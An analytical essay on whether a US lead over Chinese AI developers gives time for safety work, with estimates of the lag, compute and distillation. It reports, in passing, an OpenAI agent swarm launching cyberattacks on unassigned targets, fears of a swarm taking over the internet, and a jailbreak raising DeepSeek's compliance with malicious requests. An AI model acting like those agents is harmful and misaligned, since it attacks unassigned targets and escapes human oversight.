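# Relying on a US lead over China in AI: does it improve governance or shorten the time for safety work?

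## The two claims about a US lead

The United States and China are the only two countries with well-funded companies working at or near the frontier of artificial intelligence (AI). The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. American companies are ahead, and their lead is the number of months since the best US models had the capability that the best Chinese models have now. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, estimated the lead at at least several months.

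The US government has tried for some years to protect that lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the policy to the Biden administration, which restricted China's access to advanced chips and expertise. Part of the motive was a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, would gain irreversible dominance.

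Supporters of a wide US lead now also argue that it would let the US regulate its AI companies, test their models and slow them down, whereas in a close race every month of caution benefits China. Critics answer that the effort to stay ahead makes AI advance faster, so that dangerous systems arrive sooner, and that nobody will use the extra time for safety anyway. Many people on both sides want more time for safety work, meaning the alignment research, testing, security and oversight intended to make powerful AI controllable, but they disagree about whether a lead provides it.

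### The case for a lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for a US lead in several essays and interviews, starting from the question of who should build the most powerful AI first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power, and compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Anthropic also warns of repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and enforcement, which has limited their reach, and powerful AI could remove that limit. The company also regards Chinese developers as less careful. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious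 requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for US reference models.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questioned this first step. He agreed that the US cannot just stop while China continues, but objected that Amodei never explains which capabilities the lead consists of, how large it must be, or how a better model turns into military dominance. Drones, for example, also need factories, minerals and trained engineers. He also found it inconsistent that Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, yet assumes when he discusses China that the same systems will obey the state that owns them. If Bauschard is right, a brief or narrow Chinese lead would do less harm than Amodei supposes, and the US could accept a greater risk of falling behind in order to be careful.

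In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the US and China were neck and neck at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing, because the technology has so much economic and military value. Opponents of US safety legislation had argued that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct". Anthropic extends the point to firms and governments, arguing that with Chinese labs level or close behind, private companies would feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to require such testing.

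That prediction about incentives is more persuasive for some kinds of caution than for others. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, while the US has a tenfold advantage in computing power. If this is roughly right, a close race is a poor reason to refuse ordinary regulation. It is still a serious reason to hesitate over slowing the development of the models themselves, which would affect the race far more.

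A wide lead would ease the dilemma. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the US were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making sure its own systems were safe and still be ahead. He offered this as a guess and allowed that the whole approach might prove futile. Spending the lead means slowing down in this way for safety and accepting that the follower comes closer.

In the same interview, he said the US could stay ahead by accelerating or by holding China back. He expected some acceleration to be necessary, but warned that the more the US accelerates, the less time it has to be careful. He therefore emphasised export controls, which are US and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These restrict China's access to compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models, which comes mainly from specialised chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying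 for Anthropic before the US Senate, called access to such chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

In May 2026 Anthropic argued that if the US and its allies act now, they may be able to lock in a lead over China of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when it expects AI with transformative effects on the economy and society to have arrived. It asked for tighter export controls, faster adoption of AI in democracies, and action against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, developers legitimately use their best models to train cheaper versions, and the dispute is over Chinese firms distilling American models without approval. China's Commerce Ministry calls the accusations groundless and the technique common,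 according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Four months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) moved from keeping the option of slowing down to calling for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. One of his reasons was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. He wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had assigned them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

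His plan would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, have companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and then seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Without that coordination, as Bauschard summarises the passage, the democracies can slow down only by the amount that American companies are ahead, since Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed by more. To allow a greater slowdown, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of data centres outside China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He forecast that such measures, done well, would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years, as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*.

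These figures are hard to reconcile. Amodei hoped that slowing down would give "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which is about as long as the entire lead Anthropic hopes the US will have by 2028. If the US used a quarter of its lead, as in his 2025 example, a lead of 12 to 24 months would allow only three to six months of caution. The timing is also a problem, because the lead would widen over three to five years and the swarm he fears could appear within one. He has a partial answer, which is that export controls would replenish the lead while the US uses it up, and that any slowdown China joined would not reduce the lead at all. But the first depends on how fast the controls work, and the second depends on China agreeing to slow down.

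### The case against relying on it

Critics start from a trade-off that Amodei himself described to ChinaTalk. Using money and talent to outrun China also makes American models reach the dangerous level sooner, meaning the capability at which a badly aligned or misused model could cause a catastrophe. Competition can spread this acceleration to other developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defended Anthropic's strategy of setting an example from the front of the industry, but acknowledged that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, drew the harsher conclusion that Anthropic, by racing to lead on safety, induces its rivals to race too. Amodei was writing about companies, and whether countries respond to one another in the same way is a separate empirical question, though the incentives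 he describes for a close race suggest that they might.

Faster American progress can also speed up Chinese progress. Each American advance gives Chinese developers published ideas, proven methods, cheaper data, model outputs to distil and secrets to steal. These are all forms of drafting, a cycling term for riding in another rider's slipstream. Anthropic itself attributes the closeness of Chinese labs partly to large-scale distillation, along with their talent and their use of gaps in the export controls. To the extent that Anthropic is right, faster American development extends the lead less than it appears to, because Chinese development speeds up too.

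Critics also doubt that anyone with a lead would use it to slow down. Amodei's September essay urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", NDTV reported. Unlike the 2025 example, which specified how much of the lead to use, that goal doesn't specify how large a lead is enough to slow down. Anthropic rejects the idea that the contest has a finish line and expects an ongoing struggle for advantage. That is probably realistic, but it means a government with a 12-month lead can always find reasons to want 18 months before it slows down.

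Some supporters of a US lead want it for its own sake, not to allow more caution. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*), and he opposes slowing down because America might lose its advantage. KPBS reports that he described calls for government to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy". Anthropic later delayed one of its own training runs, so a frontier company will sometimes give up time, but whether to give up some of a national lead is a political decision that Anthropic can't make.

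Some who favour slowing down think the US lead is too small to matter much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He writes that the US lead is "nowhere near that long", so an international agreement is likely necessary. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an agreement. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would favour developing AI as slowly as possible without losing to China, while slowing China down, which is close to Amodei's position. The two sides differ largely on order. Amodei would build the lead first and treats agreement with China as the hardest step, while Lifland and his colleagues would seek the agreement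 before relying on the lead.

### The gap and the calendar

A policy can widen the US lead over China while shortening the time before anyone reaches the dangerous level of AI capability. Much of the argument goes wrong because people treat the lead and the time left as the same quantity.

Let U be the number of months until American developers reach the dangerous level if they do not slow down, and let C be the number of months until Chinese developers reach it. The US lead at that level is C − U. Suppose China's date does not depend on what the US does next. If the US uses its whole lead to slow down and reaches the level at the same time as China, the time available is U + (C − U) = C. Under this assumption, the longest the US can put off reaching the level without being overtaken depends only on when China would reach it.

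The following figures are invented, and serve only to show how the quantities move.

| Policy | US reaches the dangerous level | China reaches it | Lead | Longest delay, with the lead fully spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| Hold China back | 24 months | 42 months | 18 months | 42 months |
| Speed up the US, China unaffected | 12 months | 30 months | 18 months | 30 months |
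| Speed up the US, China pulled along | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | 24 months |

The US can reach the same 18-month lead by holding China back or by speeding up its own progress. Holding China back adds a year of possible delay, while speeding up the US adds none, because the US must use all the time it gained by accelerating just to get back to the 30 months it started with. If US acceleration also speeds up China, the lead doubles but the longest possible delay shrinks by six months. These figures assume that the US uses its lead to delay. If it doesn't, acceleration cuts the time left from 24 months to 12, whether or not China speeds up too.

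Supporters of acceleration have two replies. The first is that safety research is more useful when done on more capable models. Amodei compared safety work on the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and considers current models far more instructive. On that view, 18 months of research on models just short of the dangerous level might be worth more than a longer period spent on weaker ones. This argument has merit, but it works only if the leader actually stops short of that level and does the research. The second reply is that safety was never the only purpose of a lead. Someone who mainly wants a democracy to develop powerful AI first can reasonably welcome an 18-month lead however the US obtains it.

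Real proposals mix the two kinds of policy. Export controls and action against distillation aim mainly to delay China. The effect of faster AI adoption in democracies is less certain, because it brings American companies revenue that they can spend on more compute, which speeds up their progress. Anthropic also expects the lead in compute to compound and become durable, because more compute yields better algorithms and models increasingly help to build their own successors. This is the beginning of the process that Amodei wanted to restrain by September. A lead that grows this way does so because the frontier is moving faster, which leaves less calendar time for safety work.

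China's date could also move later instead of staying fixed. If Chinese developers depend heavily on drafting, a slowdown at the American frontier would leave them less to copy. In *America First*, mtslive thinks it plausible that coordinated pacing among US labs would also slow open models (models that anyone can download) from the rest of the world, and so preserve the American lead. In that case, the US could slow down by more months than the length of its lead without being overtaken. mtslive calls the idea speculation, and it applies only to the share of Chinese progress that depends on American models.

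## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Researchers estimate the lead from test scores. They take the best Chinese model's score, find when an American model first reached it, and count the months between the two releases. Analysts call this the backward-looking gap.

Many of these comparisons use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines a model's results on many standard tests, called benchmarks, into a single number. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in late March, scored 144.0, and OpenAI's o3, released in mid-April, scored 146.8. The best American score therefore passed Alibaba's at some point between those two releases, which puts Alibaba between three and four months behind.

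The scores are estimates too. Epoch AI gives Qwen3 a confidence interval of 141.9 to 148.4 and reports that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval covers more than five months of progress. A difference of a month or two between published gaps may be noise.

The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Suppose Chinese models are D points behind and improve by c points a month, while American models improve by a points a month. The backward-looking gap is D/a and the forward-looking gap is D/c. The two are equal if both countries improve at the same steady speed, and the forward-looking gap is longer if China is slower. The forward-looking gap is more relevant to a slowdown, because the longest possible delay depends on when China reaches the dangerous level, but nobody can measure it in advance.

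In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated both gaps for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Its provisional ECI score of 155.5 fell between those of two OpenAI models from earlier that year, which put the backward-looking gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines fitted to each country's best models gave 6.1 months. But in April Anthropic had already announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model with an estimated score of 161. If the Chinese trend continued, Chinese models would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview. Based on the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, the gap would be a little under nine months.

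That forecast has held up so far. In December 2026, eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* still predicted a Chinese equivalent "within months".

### The main estimates

Epoch AI found that American companies developed every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 to December 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The 14-month gap probably dates from the period after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year, and Epoch AI notes that no model since has led for much more than three months. If that early gap raised the average, the typical gap in 2024 and 2025 was somewhat shorter than seven months.

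Epoch AI has not updated this comparison, but in May 2026 it published a similar one between closed and open-weight models. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI found that since January, open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and eight ECI points. Gaining eight points takes about seven months at the usual rate of 14 points a year, so the frontier had probably been rising faster than usual. An open-weight developer improving at the usual rate would need closer to seven months than four to reach the frontier's May level.

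In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI adapted its method from the statistics of school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On this scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and the best American model tested, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. Each additional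 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high as DeepSeek V4's.

Estimates for cybersecurity alone are similar. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. It was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had earlier put the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

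More recent general estimates have changed little. 80,000 Hours reported in December 2026 that the best Chinese models scored about as well as American models had six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the same month, gives a lag of six to seven months, but it starts from Epoch AI's average, so it adds little independent evidence.

The highest recent figure, nine months, is a projection from November 2026, when nobody had yet measured a gap that large. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the gap could grow from between three and six months to as much as nine if restrictions on rented chips and on distillation slowed Chinese developers. The article supports this with Epoch AI's finding of a six-to-seven-month gap for GLM-5.3, which it presents as a gap in general intelligence, although Epoch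 AI measured only cybersecurity. It does show a change in the autumn, when Z.ai reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips.

### Why some reports find almost no gap

The smallest estimates of the gap are expressed as percentages. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported a 3% gap on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that the gap had been 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called 3% the lowest on record.

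Converting these figures into months requires knowing how fast the leader's score was rising. If the leader gains one point a month, a three-point deficit is a three-month lag. If the leader is close to full marks, its score barely rises, and a follower can close most of the gap in points while staying just as far behind in time. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 show how much the choice of test matters.

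| Test | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 99% | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 81% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% | 33 |
| PortBench, non-public | Software engineering | 44% | 78% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 71% | 39 |

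The size of the gap between the same two models depends on the test. The mathematics test alone suggests that China has nearly caught up, while PortBench, which asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language, suggests a wide gap. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* addresses this by comparing each generation of models on the tests that defined the frontier at the time, because demanding tests eventually become too easy to separate the best models.

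Even on a broad index, the measured gap can change when the publisher changes the tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on a composite index, gave Kimi K3 57 points in July. By August Kimi K3 had 60, three behind Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In September, after the company had revised the index, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Kimi K3* listed it at 44, nine behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, after another change of method, the best Chinese model had 47 points, 18 behind the best American one at 65. The gap widened partly because American models improved and partly because the tests changed, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

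Kimi K3 also prompted the year's boldest claim of parity. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building the visible parts of websites and apps. Kimi K3 also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot, its developer, listed. But the blogger scaling01 noted that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and that none tested cybersecurity or advanced mathematics. On Epoch AI's difficult mathematics benchmark, Kimi K3 scored below an OpenAI model that was seven months old. scaling01 calculated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agentic work and short coding problems.

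Cybersecurity tests showed a much larger difference. UK AISI and CAISI tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The most serious outcome was running code of the model's choice on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. These results matter more for misuse than Kimi K3's skill at building web pages, but the institutes did not estimate a lag in months from these results.

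Developers can also tune models to well-known tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says this is standard across much of the industry and that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. American companies do it too, so tuning distorts the measured gap only if Chinese companies do more of it or gain more from it. DeepSeek V4's results are some evidence that they do. The model looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests. Selective reporting alone could explain the difference, but either way DeepSeek's own figures understate the gap.

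CAISI has an interest in finding a large gap, because it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which writes rules restricting China's access to chips and would look better if those rules appeared to work. Outsiders also can't fully check its results on non-public tests. But CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, published its statistical method, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to rule out errors in running the model. Its estimate is also only a month above the average from Epoch AI, which has no role in export controls. CAISI's interest is a reason to want independent replication, but it probably doesn't explain most of the eight-month gap.

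### Release dates and hidden models

Almost all of these estimates count from public release, but companies often have a model for some time before then. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model in April and released Fable 5, which has a similar ECI score, in June. Analysts could therefore choose dates up to three and a half months apart for nearly the same capability.

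ChinaTalk adds two months to the US lead because, it argues, American companies often hold back their best models while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The two months are a personal estimate, and outsiders know little about what Chinese companies have finished but not released. Still, it is plausible that the lead is longer than release dates suggest. The date a model is finished is also more useful for this debate than its release date, because a company can start to test the model, or use it to build the next one, as soon as it exists.

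It is harder to establish whether the gap is widening or narrowing. UK AISI's estimates of the gap in cybersecurity shrank between early 2025 and 2026, while The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interpreted CAISI's results as showing that Chinese models were losing ground. When scaling01 extrapolated the trends, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never did on the ECI. The broad evaluations all show that Chinese models lag, and Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that they showed this consistently over the past year.

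### A range for the lead

A reasonable central estimate of the US lead at the end of 2026 is seven months, with a range of four to nine. The lower end matches Epoch AI's smallest gap between the two countries and its average for open-weight models in early 2026. The upper end is Epoch AI's seven-month average plus ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models, so the range also includes CAISI's estimate of eight. Estimates of one or two months are a poor basis for planning because they depend on indexes that heavily weight a few kinds of task.

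The forward-looking estimate of about 11 months is also worth testing for a slowdown that begins just after a large American advance, though it assumes that the Chinese trend of mid-2026 continues. Even that estimate is below 12 months, the low end of Anthropic's target for 2028.

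## Why China trails and how it stays close

Chinese AI companies have far less compute than their American rivals. Judging by compute alone, they should be more than seven months behind, but they make up part of the gap by building on American work. US export controls limit China's compute, and newer measures are meant to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models.

### From compute to months

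According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, IFP concluded that this advantage alone should put China about 13 months behind.

How many months of lead a compute advantage gives depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Suppose a model's capability depends on effective compute (the amount of processing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms). If American effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and Chinese companies always have 1/R as much, then they trail by L months, where L = 12 × ln R / ln g. IFP's figures of a 16-fold advantage and a 13-month lead fit a g of about 13. At that rate, each doubling of the American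 advantage adds about three and a quarter months to the lead.

With eightfold growth, the same 16-fold advantage would give a lead of 16 months, and with twentyfold growth only 11. An advantage in chips gives a shorter lead when AI advances faster. The formula also assumes that the two countries' algorithms are equally good. That assumption already includes some of the benefit China gets from following the US, because Chinese developers learn methods from American research. If they had to discover every method themselves, they would probably be more than 13 months behind.

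The compute ratio is uncertain too. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the US five times China's compute and expects China to be three to six months behind. Under the formula, a fivefold advantage gives a lead of seven and a half months. Estimates of the ratio differ partly over what to count, since both countries divide their chips among many AI companies and other uses. IFP's comparison of top companies is probably more relevant, because the lead depends on how much compute the best-equipped companies can put into their best models. Individual companies can differ greatly. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

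Export controls explain only part of this. The AI Futures Project estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Converted into months in the same way, the difference in spending amounts to a lag of six and a half months, and the higher price to about two.

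That split probably understates the effect of the controls, because a company can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell it. IFP's *The H20 Problem* quotes Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, as saying that money had never been his company's problem but bans on advanced chips were. Other Chinese companies may have less money. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so some of the compute gap would remain even if Washington lifted every restriction.

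### What drafting wins back

Distillation is so useful to Chinese developers short of compute because it lets them train on solutions that American models have already found, without repeating the search. That search is part of reinforcement learning, which developers now use to improve their best models after the models have learned from a large body of text. The model tries many solutions to a problem, and the training strengthens whatever worked. American companies now spend more than half their compute on techniques of this kind, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times.

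IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months for China, which leaves roughly the lead that analysts measure. Under the conversion above, 6.5 months equals a fourfold increase in compute, and 80,000 Hours likewise compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly told the Hindustan Times that, without distillation, a gap of three to six months could almost double, to somewhat less than a year.

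The experimental evidence comes mainly from DeepSeek. IFP calibrated its estimate partly on the company's distillation experiments with its reasoning model, R1. The Hindustan Times describes a DeepSeek experiment in which a small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. This is a large gain for little effort, but the teacher was DeepSeek's own model, the student was small, and answers in mathematics are easy to check. The result doesn't show how many months a large Chinese model gains from an American one that the Chinese developers can only query from outside.

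Anthropic's counts show how much Chinese companies want the data. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that the company's first detailed report attributed over 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months, including 151 million from Alibaba. Some of that increase may reflect better detection. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture. But the White House said that Moonshot trained the model with data illicitly obtained from American companies and used banned American chips in Thailand, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

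None of these counts measures how much the models improved. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Interconnects examined what the first three companies had used Claude for and judged the impact "very mixed", but noted that they may also have used it in ways nobody tracked. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra writes that distilled data serves mostly as a starting point, and that the major gains come from the reinforcement learning a company then does itself. The researcher thinks Chinese experts could write training data of similar quality, and suspects that Chinese companies distil because it's much cheaper. If so, losing access to American models would raise their costs and delay them for a while, but they could replace much of what they lost.

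It is also hard to separate the effect of drafting from that of other things that help Chinese companies. Subtracting a seven-month lead from 13 months leaves six months for all of them to explain, including talent, stolen secrets and any chips that IFP failed to count. ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, partly because a company that waits a few months can buy the same datasets and practice tasks for perhaps a tenth of the price. Sytsma (2026) writes more generally in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once someone demonstrates an AI capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. But ChinaTalk also believes that the true lead is nine months once unreleased models are included, which leaves only four months for drafting to explain, unless Chinese companies have handicaps besides compute.

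The US now leads by four to nine months, which leaves another four to nine months for drafting to explain. IFP's figure of 6.5 months is therefore plausible for all drafting together, but probably high for distillation alone. Without drafting, China would be about a year behind, give or take several months.

### What export controls can do

Export controls, which also cover the fast memory that AI chips need, have left China far behind in production. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US produces about 50 times as much AI compute as China. Feith, in a piece published by the Hudson Institute, cites IFP's 2026 estimates of US production equivalent to about 6.9 million Nvidia B300 chips, and production by Huawei, China's leading chip designer, equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000. Memory is a particular problem, and Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year, relying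 otherwise on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

Chinese companies have more compute than these figures suggest because they use American chips. 80,000 Hours expects such chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese firms buy some of these chips legally, smuggle others, and rent most of them. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home.

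Lennart Heim, who researches compute and AI policy, estimated in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that the US had about ten times China's total compute. He argued that export controls constrain China's AI industry as a whole more than any single model. China can concentrate enough chips to train a flagship model, but it can't train as many models at once, try as many ideas or serve as many users as the US can.

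Heim also listed repeated enforcement failures. The first rules, in 2022, contained errors that let Nvidia sell slightly modified chips, which DeepSeek used. In the worst failure, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made around three million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, enough to match about a million Nvidia H100 chips.

He expected China to match American models in 2025, but it didn't, so scarce compute seems to have held back China's best models more than he predicted. He was more cautious about the future, and thought that controls might have more effect as training runs grew. Matching a cluster of 100,000 leading American chips might take 300,000 Chinese ones, more energy and harder engineering. His distinction between one model and a whole industry may also matter less if AI systems do more of the research themselves, because total compute will then limit how many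 of them can work at once, and so how quickly the best model improves.

Converting compute to months gives a rough idea of what tighter controls could achieve. The figures below extend IFP's 13-month estimate to other ratios and are not IFP's forecasts.

| American compute advantage | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation is worth four times as many chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 10 months | 3 months |
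| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 32 times | 16 months | 10 months |
| 50 times | 18 months | 12 months |

Halving China's compute would add about three months to the US lead. Even if Chinese companies had only as much compute as today's production ratio implies, the lead would be about 12 months with distillation and 18 without it. These leads are close to an upper limit for the next few years, because the American chips already in China will keep working.

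Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* predicts that cutting off all of China's access to American chips, models and chipmaking tools would produce a lead of years. But Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote that a lead of more than "a year or two" was unrealistic even with extremely aggressive controls, as Fortune (2025) reported. Allen's limit looks more realistic because, by the estimate above, a 24-month lead from compute alone would require a compute advantage of about 170 times.

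### Closing the rental route

Until recently, US rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but allowed those companies to rent the same chips abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced compute to companies headquartered in China. Some operators already doing this must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

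Chinese companies report, through unnamed sources, that the rule could delay their models. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* quotes a source who blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, but expects that to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. One person estimated that Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027.

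If Kimi K4 came out six months late and no better than Moonshot had planned, it would be six months further behind the American frontier. China as a whole might lose less, because another company could have the best Chinese model by then. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic hardware. Moonshot is trying to rent more compute in Europe, and the case-by-case review may let some existing contracts continue.

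There is some evidence that enforcement works when governments put effort into it. 80,000 Hours reports that after Washington threatened to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. But controls on hardware alone still let Chinese companies rent compute abroad. The November rule is the first real test of restricting those rentals as well.

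### Stopping distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers and try to detect and block people who collect outputs for training. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data harvested by 90–99%, and that it might give up 5–7% of its revenue as a result. OpenAI says testers who tried to recover hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time before its new safeguards and less than 1% afterwards. These are the companies' own figures, and they measure how much data escapes, which is only loosely related to how much Chinese models improve.

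Anthropic expects people to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers can disguise who is using a model, and a coding assistant has to show customers the code it writes, which they can test and train on. ChinaTalk thinks coding by AI agents is where Chinese companies have gained the most from following US companies, and where they are closest to the US. That is unfortunate for safety, because AI research is mostly software work, so better coding brings recursive self-improvement closer.

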